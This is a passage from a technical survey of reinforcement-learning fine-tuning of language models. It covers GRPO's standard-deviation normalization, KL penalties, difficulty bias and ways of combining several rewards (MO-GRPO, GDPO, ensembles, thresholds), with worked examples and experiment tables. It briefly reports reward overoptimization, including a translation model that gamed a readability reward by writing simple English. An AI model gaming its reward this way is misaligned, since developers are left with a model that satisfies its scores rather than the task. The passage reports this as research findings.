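The coefficient β·σ depends on the success rate, and training changes the success rate. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, follows this loop for 0/1 rewards and large groups. Each round takes σ from the policy of the round before and then solves the KL-penalized problem exactly. A correct and a wrong answer differ by 1/σ in advantage, so by the tilting formula the success rate pₙ after round n satisfies

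log[pₙ/(1 − pₙ)] = log[p_ref/(1 − p_ref)] + 1/(β·σₙ₋₁)

with σₙ₋₁ = √(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + ε)

where p_ref is the reference policy's success rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Since the added term is always positive, any success rate at which the process settles is higher than p_ref.

In the 0.9/0.1 example with β = 1, the success rate starts at 0.1, moves to 0.757, 0.534 and 0.452 in successive rounds, and settles at 0.453. Without normalization it was 0.232. The first round overshoots because σ is only 0.3 at the start. At the fixed point σ is 0.498, so the effective coefficient is about half of β, and the result is close to the 0.451 from doubling the raw reward. With groups of 8, the same calculation gives about 0.42.

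Multiplying the reward by 10 no longer moves the fixed point, unless the rewards are so small that ε dominates the divisor. With ε at 10⁻⁵, the value in Mroueh's plots, rewards of 0 and 0.001 lead to a success rate of only 0.132.

Normalization also makes the result more sensitive to β. If β falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the optimum without normalization rises from 0.279 to 0.370, while the fixed point with normalization jumps from 0.584 to nearly 1. As the policy becomes more reliable, σ shrinks, which weakens the penalty and lets the policy become more reliable still. For the same reason, there can be more than one fixed point. At β = 1, a policy that already succeeded more than about 97% of the time would rise to nearly 100% instead of falling back to 45%. In some settings the success rate never settles and keeps swinging up and down, as in Mroueh's example with β = 5 and a reference success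 rate of 0.001. The swings occur because σ is taken from the previous round, so smaller steps should damp them.

Mroueh trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics problems at β = 0.1. Its average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The rate climbed quickly to 1 on some questions, oscillated on others, and hardly moved on questions that the reference model never solved. These trajectories resemble the ones the theory predicts, but the average is a weak test of the theory. At β = 0.1, the formula gives a fixed point near 1 for every question that the reference model solved even once in 50 attempts. Questions it never solved may explain part of why the average fell short of that, and one pass over the training data may have been too short.

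The recursion uses KL(π‖π_ref), whereas GRPO's actual penalty, as in Shah and colleagues' table, behaves like the reverse. Vojnovic and Yun work with the actual penalty and look for stationary policies, meaning policies that a further update would leave unchanged. If q is the reference probability of the better of two answers, then in large groups its final probability is

[1 + 2β²q + √(1 + 4β²q(1 − q))] / (2 + 2β²)

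The result depends on which answer has the higher reward, but not on the reward's size. In the 0.9/0.1 example with β = 1, the better answer gets a probability of 0.592, compared with 0.316 for the same penalty without normalization. This probability is never below 1/(1 + β²) as long as the reference policy sometimes gave the better answer, however rarely. At β = 0.04, a common default at the time, that minimum is 0.998, so the penalty barely restrains the policy on a question with two possible answers.

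With groups of 2, the advantages are always +1 for the better response and −1 for the worse one, so normalization keeps only the sign of the reward gap. The final probability in the example is then 0.316. If the rewards are noisy, the result depends on how often one answer beats the other. An answer that wins 75% of the comparisons and loses 25% has a margin of 0.5, which doubles the effective coefficient and lowers the final probability to 0.171.

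Ignoring the size of the gap between scores is harmless when a checker gives 0 or 1. With a learned reward model, it has the same drawback as in Dreamer 4, because two responses that score 5.00 and 5.01 get the same advantages as two that score 0 and 5. Larger groups don't fix this when all the responses to a prompt score nearly the same.

### Difficulty bias or adaptive step size

Many developers now train without a KL penalty on tasks with a checker. The division then has no KL coefficient to change, but it still changes how much each prompt counts. In large groups, it multiplies the gradient of a prompt's success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which gives the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p). *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) likewise finds that GRPO approximately maximizes the average of arcsin(√p) over prompts, while REINFORCE, the plainest policy-gradient method,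 maximizes the average of p.

Both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt. They differ when one network can improve on some prompts only by getting worse on others. Raising a prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% adds 0.083 to 2·arcsin(√p), the same as raising another prompt's from 50% to about 54%. A developer who wants the most correct answers overall would value the second change about four times as much.

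Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias and propose removing the division by σ. Their method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), uses r − μ as the advantage. It also stops dividing by response length, which had made the penalty for long wrong answers too small. In their comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO stopped responses from growing without limit and made wrong answers much shorter. The experiment doesn't show whether dividing by σ does any harm, because they removed both normalizations together and the length term directly explains the shorter answers.

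The argument for keeping the division by σ is that it adjusts the step size. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove that, in a simplified model with one correct answer per prompt, the curvature of a prompt's success rate p is at most a constant times p(1 − p). The optimizer can safely take larger steps where the curvature is low, as it is when p is near 0 or 1, and dividing by σ makes the steps larger there. They also prove a faster convergence bound for GRPO than for REINFORCE when the average σ over prompts and training steps is below 0.4.

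They then compared three versions of the same training run, which differed only in the divisor. The table shows final accuracy in percent, averaged over three random seeds.

| Model and test | Prompt's own σ | Batch σ | No division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, easier grade-school problems | 97.2 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| 1.5 billion, harder grade-school problems | 87.1 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| 1.5 billion, competition problems (level 2 of 5) | 58.3 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
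| 7 billion, competition problems, mostly solved at the start | 85.9 | 85.4 | 86.1 |

The small model scored 2 to 4 points higher when rewards were divided by each prompt's own σ than when they were not, with standard deviations of about 0.4 to 1.5 points between seeds. For the larger model, the three versions were indistinguishable. When trained on a harder set, the larger model scored about 6 points higher with division on a held-out competition test, but that was a single run on a small test.

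Ge and colleagues attribute the lack of gain in the last row of the table to the model's starting point. The model already solved 68% of the training prompts, so only a minority still produced a gradient, and those had similar success rates. Two other limits on the gain apply equally to the small model, which benefited anyway. The first is that AdamW, a variant of Adam, absorbs any constant factor, so only differences between prompts matter. The second is that these differences are small in groups of 8. The measured standard deviation of a group with both right and wrong answers lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it can change the relative weight of two such prompts by a factor of at most 1.5.

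The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Ge and colleagues' bound for GRPO assumes that the gradients of different prompts are at right angles, so that improving on one prompt doesn't worsen performance on another. In that case, the weights act only as step sizes and can't change which policy is best. When prompts compete for the same parameters, the weights determine how much performance on one prompt is traded for performance on another. Gradients measured during training were nearly at right angles at the start and increasingly aligned or opposed later, so Liu and colleagues' objection should matter more as training goes on.

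Ge and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the larger steps without the bias. It picks each prompt with a probability proportional to its σ, then divides the prompt's update by σ. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update has the same direction as REINFORCE's. On the 7-billion-parameter model this version reached 87.1%, a point above the unnormalized version, where the standard deviation between seeds was 0.6. Much of the benefit probably comes from no longer wasting samples on prompts that the model always or never solves.

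Other evidence is mixed. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs with Dr. GRPO and 0.526 in one run with standard GRPO. The difference between the methods was no larger than the difference between seeds. Bay and Yearick calculated the weights for 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates. Dividing by σ raised the share of the total gradient that goes to very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation with 6,000 independent prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. Because training on one simulated prompt can't affect another, the simulation shows the benefit of the larger steps but not any harm they might do to other prompts.

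If a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group, dividing by σ can move the optimum even for a single prompt with no penalty. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a bonus for giving different answers. With groups of 4, dividing by σ moved the predicted balance between two answers from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695.

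### Which recipes keep a KL penalty

DeepSeek set the KL coefficient β to 0.04 for DeepSeekMath in 2024, with groups of 64 answers, and to 0.001 for R1 in 2025. DAPO, a widely copied 2025 recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, has no KL term, and neither does Dr. GRPO. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty is unnecessary when a rule checks the answers, because the rule, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however much the policy changes. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, keeps a KL penalty but varies its strength by subject, and DeepSeek reports that training on mathematics works with little or no penalty.

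A KL penalty can be useful even with a perfect checker. Large training systems often save time by generating responses with a slightly outdated copy of the policy. When Shah and colleagues trained a model with copies 5, 10 or 20 updates old, runs without a penalty were sometimes unstable, and a correctly placed penalty with coefficient β = 0.005 stabilized them. When every response came from the current policy, smaller values of β gave better results.

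If a developer keeps the penalty but stops dividing by σ, the trained policy again depends on the reward's scale, and β needs retuning whenever the reward's units change. Subtracting the group mean has a smaller effect. Because μ includes the response being scored, r − μ is on average only (G − 1)/G of the advantage over an independent baseline. Bay and Yearick note that the learning rate absorbs this factor, which is true without a KL penalty, but with one the effective coefficient becomes β·G/(G − 1). In the 0.9/0.1 example at β = 1, this lowers the success rate from 0.232 to 0.210 with groups of 8, and to 0.155 with groups of 2.

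Without a KL penalty, an entropy bonus or another added term, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the optimum, whether or not they are divided by their standard deviation. It can still change how training proceeds, because many systems cap the length of each gradient, and without normalization larger rewards produce gradients that reach the cap more often. If some prompts have rewards of 0 and 10 while others have 0 and 1, Dr. GRPO gives the first kind ten times the weight, whereas GRPO treats both alike.

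## Adding several rewards: relative scale acts as a set of weights

Developers usually want a model to be good in several ways at once, so they often train it on the sum of several rewards. The relative scale of those rewards affects which response has the highest total, even without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. Suppose response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and response B scores 0.4 and 2. B has the higher total, 2.4 to 1.9. Multiplying the helpfulness scores by any factor above 2 gives A the higher total. With a factor of 10, for example, A leads 10 to 6.

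When a developer maximizes w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂, multiplying r₁ by 10 has the same effect as multiplying w₁ by 10, so "equal weights" is meaningless until the units of both rewards are fixed. If both rewards come from Bradley-Terry fits, their units depend on how consistently labellers agree, so the goal they agree about more gets more weight. Adding a constant to either reward doesn't change which policy is optimal, because it shifts every response's total by the same amount.

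GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't remove the dependence on relative scale, because it divides the total rather than each reward separately. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that rescaling one component can change which responses GRPO favours. The method it proposes normalizes each reward before adding them, as does a similar method named GDPO.

Developers often find the weights by trial and error. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trained models on a helpfulness reward minus ν times a harm score, with seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. When ν was 0.5 or below, or 5 or above, the model improved on one goal at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as a weight that changed during training. This range applies only to those two scoring models, since doubling the harm scores would have halved the best values of ν.

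### Common scale and relative scale

With a KL penalty, the tilting formula applies to the weighted sum:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp((w₁·r₁(y) + w₂·r₂(y))/β) / Z

Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often, β = 1 and both weights are 1.

| Helpfulness multiplied by | Safety multiplied by | Probability of A | KL(π‖π_ref), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37.8% | 0.030 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.7% | 0.653 |
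| 2 | 1 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 98.2% | 0.603 |

Multiplying all the rewards by the same factor, as in the second row, moves the policy further along the same regularization path, just as with a single reward. Multiplying only one reward puts the policy on a different path and usually also changes its distance from the reference. That distance can shrink. For example, doubling the helpfulness reward returns the policy to the reference, because the two reward differences between A and B then cancel.

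Some papers, such as *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026), keep the two effects apart by requiring the weights to sum to 1. The weights then express only the trade-off, and β controls the distance from the reference policy. With weights of 10/11 and 1/11 on the original scores, the optimal policy gives A 59% of the time instead of 98.2%. The convention doesn't fix the units of the rewards, so doubling both still halves the effective KL coefficient.

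Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a formula for which goals improve. If s is the combined score, a small training step of size η changes the average of reward r_m by about

η·Cov(r_m, s)

where the covariance is over the responses that the current policy gives, averaged over prompts. In the A/B example with equal probabilities, helpfulness has a variance of 0.0625 and a covariance of −0.125 with safety. With equal weights, its covariance with the total is 0.0625 − 0.125 = −0.0625, so training makes the model less helpful. If helpfulness is multiplied by k, the sign changes at k = 2, as before.

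A reward's influence depends on how much it varies among the model's own responses. A reward that can range from 0 to 100 has no influence if every response scores 80. Because this variation changes as the policy changes, fixed weights can favour one goal early in training and another later.

Lu and Jiang also compared nine ways of combining rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity when training models on mathematics. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, eight of the nine improved conciseness and clarity but lowered accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, only the fixed weighted sum made this tradeoff, so the rule for combining rewards is only part of the explanation. Their own method raises a reward's weight whenever that reward's covariance with the update falls below a target. On the Qwen2.5 model, it ended with an accuracy of 0.435, compared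 with 0.358 for fixed weights, but this was still 0.101 below its peak.

Some compromises can't be reached with any fixed weights, and this limitation motivates *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025). Suppose response C scores 0.65 for helpfulness and 1.45 for safety. It is safer than A and more helpful than B, but no pair of weights gives it the highest total. A policy that gives A and B equally often averages 0.65 and 1.5, so it is as helpful as C and slightly safer on average. C is better only if the developer wants each response to be balanced, or if the network can't produce the right mixture.

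### The minimum, and ensembles of reward models

A developer who wants no goal neglected can score each response by its lowest reward. A's lowest reward is 0.9 and B's is 0.4, so A ranks higher. Adding 1 to every helpfulness score changes these minima to 1 and 1.4, so B ranks higher, even though the same shift doesn't affect the ranking by summed reward.

Multiplying helpfulness by 10 also reverses the ranking, with minima of 1 and 2. Larger units give a goal more influence under a sum but less under a minimum, because that goal is then seldom the lowest. Only a change that applies equally to both rewards is certain to preserve the ranking.

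In language-model training, the minimum is more common in ensembles, groups of reward models that all estimate the same reward. A response that fools one model may not fool the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine k models:

- mean: (1/k)·Σ rᵢ(y)
- worst case: minᵢ rᵢ(y)
- uncertainty-weighted: mean − λ·variance, where the variance is over the k scores

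If we combine the scores of several reward models by taking their mean minus λ times their variance, the ranking of responses depends on the common scale even without a KL penalty, because multiplying all rewards by c multiplies the mean by c and the variance by c². Suppose two models give one response 3 and 1, and another response 1.6 and 1.6. With λ = 0.5, the first gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the second gets 1.6. If we halve all the scores, the first gets 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 and the second gets 0.8, so the order reverses. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead avoids this, because the standard deviation scales by the same factor as the mean.

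Shifts cause a more basic problem, because two reward models can fit the comparisons equally well while their rewards for the same prompt differ by any constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this makes the minimum and the median of an ensemble meaningless. They therefore added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls every model toward the same zero point. The mean doesn't need this correction, because the constants shift it by the same amount for every response to a prompt.

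Coste and colleagues used a large gold reward model as the judge, as Gao and colleagues had done, but flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement. When they picked the best of many sampled responses, ensembles of five small models improved the final score by about 75% over single models. Averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to overoptimization, while the two conservative rules did not. In reinforcement learning, a KL coefficient of only 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimization with the conservative rules. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably reduced performance.

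Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and found smaller benefits. On summarization, their largest ensemble won 90% of comparisons with the starting model, against 85.3% for an average single model. Taking the mean of the models' scores was usually best or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. All the models shared some errors. After training for helpfulness, for example, about half the responses contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, independent errors average out, but the policy converges to the one that a shared bias favours.

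### Adding log-sigmoids

Instead of taking the minimum, one can limit how far a high score on one goal makes up for a low score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, maximize, under the usual KL penalty,

u(y) = Σ log σ(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ_ref)

where rᵢ_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. If rᵢ is in Bradley-Terry units, σ(rᵢ − rᵢ_ref) is the probability that labellers prefer y to the reference response on goal i. Adding logarithms multiplies these probabilities, so exp(u) is the probability that y is good enough on every goal, provided that the judgements are independent once the response is given.

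In their example, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both goals, and another does so 45% of the time on one goal and 99% on the other. The raw rewards of the two responses have the same sum. The transformed rewards give probabilities of 0.81 and 0.446, so with a KL coefficient of 1, the balanced response's probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of 1.8.

Subtracting the reference score removes any constant for the prompt, but rescaling all the rewards by the same factor can still change which response ranks higher. Suppose one response is 1 below the reference on the first goal and 3 above it on the second, while another is 0.3 above on both. Their probabilities of being good on both goals are 0.256 and 0.330. Dividing all rewards by 10 changes these to 0.273 and 0.258, which reverses the order. For small differences from the reference, log σ is nearly a straight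 line, so the rule behaves like an ordinary sum. For large differences, log σ is nearly flat above the reference, so only shortfalls matter much. If the labellers were hurried, or the developer stopped the fit early, the learned rewards are too small and the rule penalizes imbalance less than intended.

The reference scores act as weights. If the reference for one goal is low, most responses exceed it easily, and training concentrates on the other goal. For reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile of the starting model's responses, because the best weighted sum had also put somewhat more weight on helpfulness. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of the raw rewards by counting how often a response exceeded the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum did better at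 every distance from the starting model. At short distances there is little reward hacking, so they attribute the gain there mainly to better balance between the two goals. At long distances the raw sum also suffered from overoptimization, and the gap was much larger.

### Thresholds

It may be easier to state how safe a model has to be than how much helpfulness a unit of safety is worth. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, analyse the problem

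maximize E[r₁] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E[r₂] ≥ J

The solution is the tilted policy for the reward r₁ + λ·r₂, where the multiplier λ is just large enough to satisfy the constraint. λ acts as a weight on r₂, but its value changes to offset any change in the units of r₂.

In the A/B example with β = 1, suppose average safety must be at least 1.8, which requires the policy to give B at least 80% of the time. Helpfulness alone would make A more likely, so the optimum gives B exactly 80% of the time, with λ = 1.89. Multiplying helpfulness by 10 raises λ to 6.39 and leaves B at 80%. With more than two responses, the scale of helpfulness would still affect the choice among policies that meet the constraint.

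The threshold has the same units and zero point as the safety scores. If someone doubles both the scores and the threshold, λ halves and the policy stays the same. If they double only the scores, or add 1 to them, even A meets the threshold, so the constraint has no effect and the probability of B falls to 38%. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) subtracts each threshold from its reward, so adding a constant to the reward is equivalent to changing the threshold.

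A reward learned from comparisons therefore needs calibration before an absolute threshold makes sense. Latham and Moharrami also describe a relative version, which requires average safety to exceed the reference policy's by a set amount. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't affect this version, but the required amount still depends on the reward's scale. This version guarantees only an improvement, though, and a small improvement on an unsafe model can leave it unsafe.

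*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses thresholds to keep each reward model within the range of scores where it is still a useful guide to quality. The multipliers act as weights that change during training. Correlations between the reward models strongly affect where those ranges end, so measuring each model separately isn't enough to find them.

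A fixed penalty for missing the threshold brings back some dependence on scale. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) subtracts λ times the amount by which the expected cost exceeds its limit, and keeps λ constant. In the A/B example without a KL penalty, giving up one unit of safety gains 0.5 units of helpfulness, so λ = 1 is enough to hold average safety at 1.8. If helpfulness is multiplied by 10, giving up one unit of safety gains 5, and the optimal policy always gives A.

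### A separate KL budget for each goal

A single KL budget makes the common scale irrelevant but not the relative scale. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, remove both by giving each goal its own budget. Their method, MO-MPO, trains a separate value function Q_k for each goal k and then updates the policy in two steps. First it finds, for each goal, the distribution over actions q_k that solves

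maximize E[Q_k] under q_k, subject to KL(q_k‖π_old) ≤ ε_k

The solution for reward k is q_k ∝ π_old·exp(Q_k/η_k), with η_k chosen so that q_k uses its full budget. The method then fits one new policy to all the q_k together, with a limit on the total change. As with a single KL budget, multiplying reward k by a positive constant multiplies η_k by the same constant, so q_k stays the same.

The budgets set the preference between the goals. Suppose the old policy chooses A and B equally often and both goals have a budget of 0.01 nats. The helpfulness distribution gives A a probability of 57% and the safety distribution gives it 43%, so the new policy, their average, stays at 50%. If the safety budget is 0.002 instead, the probability of A rises to 52%, and further updates keep moving the policy toward A.

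Abdolmaleki and colleagues multiplied the first reward by 20 in a test with three actions and two goals. An agent trained on a weighted sum then chose the best action for the first goal even when the weights were equal or favoured the second, while the choices of an agent trained with MO-MPO's separate budgets didn't change. They also trained a simulated humanoid to run while saving energy, and measured the range of good trade-offs by hypervolume, the area of outcomes that at least one trained policy beats. MO-MPO's hypervolume was 1.2 times that of a weighted sum with the original energy penalty, and 2.7 times when the penalty was multiplied by 10. On a task with five mostly compatible goals, the weighted sum had the larger hypervolume, partly because it included policies that gave one goal too much or too little priority.

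Like other normalizations, the method discards informative differences in size. If all the actions are almost equally safe, the safety distribution still uses its whole budget to favor the slightly safer ones.

### Products of gains, and adding people's utilities

When goals are multiplied instead of added, rescaling one of them doesn't change the ranking. *GTAlign* (2025) trains an assistant on √(U·L), where U measures the user's welfare and L the model's. If either is 0, the reward is 0, so neither can be ignored. Applied to helpfulness and safety, this rule ranks C first, with a product of 0.94, against 0.90 for A and 0.80 for B. Multiplying helpfulness by 10 multiplies all three products by 10, so the order stays the same. But adding 1 to helpfulness puts B first, because the ranking depends on where zero is on each goal's scale.

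We can remove this dependence on scale by maximizing the product of the gains E[rᵢ] − oᵢ, where oᵢ is the average of reward i under some default policy. Adding a constant to a reward leaves its gain unchanged, and multiplying a reward by a positive factor only multiplies the whole product by that factor, so neither changes the optimum. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) proves this invariance for allocating goods among people. Taking logarithms turns the factor into an added constant, so the sum of log gains minus a KL penalty also has the same optimum regardless of each reward's units.

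The baseline now affects the trade-off. Suppose the default policy averages 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety. Among policies that choose between A and B, the product is largest for the one that chooses A with probability 65%. If the default's safety is 0.9 instead, the best probability falls to 45%.

*Nash Gradient Aggregation as Risk Budgeting* (2026) applies the same rule to training updates. It chooses the update direction that maximizes Σ bᵢ·log(uᵢ), where uᵢ is the first-order gain on goal i and bᵢ is its importance. Goal i then has a marginal weight of bᵢ/uᵢ, so multiplying its reward by ten divides that weight by ten. Lu and Jiang included an earlier version of this method, Nash-MTL, among their nine methods, and it too lost accuracy on the Qwen2.5 model, even though it removes the effect of arbitrary reward units.

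Economists and philosophers have long faced the same problem when adding up the utilities of different people. A person's choices between gambles don't determine the scale of their utility function, so we can't tell from those choices whether a gain of 1 for one person matters more than a gain of 1 for another. One proposal is to scale every person's utility function to a variance of 1 across the available options and then add the results.

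The usual objection to this normalization is that it fixes the units by convention, so someone who barely cares about the outcome gets the same spread of utilities as someone whose livelihood depends on it. The result also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose A and B are public projects whose scores are two people's utilities. With only these options, normalization always produces a tie. Adding a third project worth 0 to the first person and 1 to the second puts B ahead. If the added project is instead worth 0.4 to the first person and 0 to the second, A comes out ahead. Neither person would prefer either addition to A.

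*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) argues for maximizing the product of people's gains, known in economics as Nash welfare. It cites a theorem that this is the only rule that satisfies two standard conditions when people's utilities can't be compared. The rule needs no common unit, but people must agree on the default outcome from which gains are measured, and it gives no extra weight to someone who actually has ten times as much at stake.

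## Normalizing each reward before adding them

GRPO adds several rewards and then normalizes the total, while some newer methods normalize each reward and then add the results. For two rewards, the two versions are:

add, then normalize: A = (r₁ + r₂ − μ)/σ

normalize, then add: A = (r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (r₂ − μ₂)/σ₂

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the total reward, and μ₁, σ₁, μ₂ and σ₂ are those of the separate rewards. The first formula divides both rewards by σ, so their relative weights don't change. The second divides each reward by its own standard deviation, so multiplying r₁ by 10 also multiplies σ₁ by 10 and leaves the advantage unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues prove this invariance for MO-GRPO, which uses the second formula.

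### How strongly each reward steers the update

As Lu and Jiang's formula implies, a small training step raises a reward in proportion to its covariance with the advantage. Ichihara and colleagues derive the matching correlations for large groups. If GRPO adds first, reward i has a correlation with the advantage of

(σᵢ² + Xᵢ)/(σ·σᵢ)

where Xᵢ is the sum of its covariances with the other rewards. If K rewards are normalized first, the correlation is

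(1 + Zᵢ)/√(K + Y)

where Zᵢ is the sum of reward i's correlations with the others and Y is the sum of all the Zᵢ. The table applies both formulas to two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5.

| Correlation between the rewards | Order | Smaller reward and advantage | Larger reward and advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Add, then normalize | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 0 | Normalize, then add | 0.71 | 0.71 |
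| −0.5 | Add, then normalize | −0.33 | 0.98 |
| −0.5 | Normalize, then add | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the rewards are independent, adding them before normalizing makes the update depend almost entirely on the one with the larger scale. When they conflict, it lowers the smaller-scale reward. Normalizing each reward first gives both equal weight, and with two rewards, neither can be negatively correlated with the normalized sum.

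That guarantee fails with three or more rewards, because rewards that measure the same thing are counted more than once. Suppose two rewards are identical and each has a correlation of −0.8 with a third. If each reward is normalized before they are added, the advantage has a correlation of 0.89 with the two identical rewards and −0.45 with the third.

### The translation experiment

Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into Japanese with two rewards. BLEURT scores accuracy against a reference translation, and jReadability scores how easy the Japanese is to read. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model. These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model:

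| Training | Readability | BLEURT | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.65 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.90 | 0.60 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.77 | 0.63 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.66 | 68.8% |

Under GRPO, the model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example, its output was a paraphrase of the source sentence in simple English that scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. When the researchers trained the same Llama model to translate into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs under GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% under MO-GRPO.

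Two further tests help locate the cause. In the first, the researchers added a large penalty for output that wasn't Chinese. GRPO's win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%, so repairing the reward removed most of the difference. In the second, they divided each reward by a fixed standard deviation measured on older data. This also prevented the failure in the Japanese task, although MO-GRPO did slightly better. A sensible relative scale therefore seems to matter more than recomputing the scale for every prompt. A weakness of fixed divisors is that the spread of rewards differs between datasets.

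Giving rewards equal influence can also leave a model's scores almost unchanged. In an instruction-following test, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. MO-GRPO moved Llama's quality score from 5.26 to 5.28 and left its length score at 0.42, while GRPO raised the quality score to 5.56 but lowered the length score to 0.37. Ichihara and colleagues consider MO-GRPO's result correct for two conflicting goals of equal importance, but a developer willing to accept somewhat longer answers in exchange for better ones would disagree.

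### GDPO step by step

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developed a similar method at NVIDIA, with weights and one more normalization. GDPO stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, and it computes advantages as follows:

1. Sample a group of responses to each prompt and score them with every reward.
2. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
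3. Multiply each result by that reward's weight and add them up.
4. Across all prompts in the batch, subtract the mean of these sums and divide by their standard deviation.

After step 2 every group already averages 0, so the subtraction in step 4 has no effect if all responses count equally. The division in that step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, since the sum of K uncorrelated normalized rewards has a standard deviation of √K. It divides all the rewards by the same number, so it doesn't change the trade-off between goals. In the researchers' tests, runs without step 4 sometimes failed to converge.

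Their main example has two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. The table shows the advantages of the two responses before step 4. They are 0.71 instead of 1 because this version of the standard deviation divides by G − 1.

| Response 1 earns | Response 2 earns | Add, then normalize | Normalize, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reward | One reward | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
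| Neither reward | Both rewards | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| One reward | Both rewards | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

GRPO treats all three cases alike, while GDPO gives a response that scores higher on both rewards twice the advantage of one that scores higher on only one. Liu, Dong and colleagues argue more generally that adding rewards before normalizing them discards information, because responses with different rewards can have the same total.

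One of their examples is wrong, though. Three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1. They say GDPO would give nonzero advantages here, but with equal weights the two normalized rewards add up to zero for every response.

GDPO does give different advantages to responses with equal total reward when one reward is rarer than the other. Suppose that one of four responses earns only the first reward, two earn only the second, and one earns neither. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage. GDPO gives 0.63 to the response with the rarer reward and 0.37 to each of the other two. If the developer values the two rewards equally, GRPO's equal advantages are correct.

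### Tool calling, mathematics and code

In the tool-calling experiment, a model had to call the right functions with the right arguments and follow an output format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
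| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Removing the division, as Dr. GRPO does, left the model unable to follow the format at all. A plausible reason is that the responses in some groups differ only in format. GRPO enlarges those small differences, but without the division they have much less effect on training than groups whose correctness scores differ by several points. On a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO had a smaller advantage over GRPO, scoring 40.9% against 39.2% for accuracy and 82.2% against 81.6% for format.

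For mathematics, one reward paid for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. Each was 0 or 1. On AIME, a hard competition test, accuracy was as follows, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
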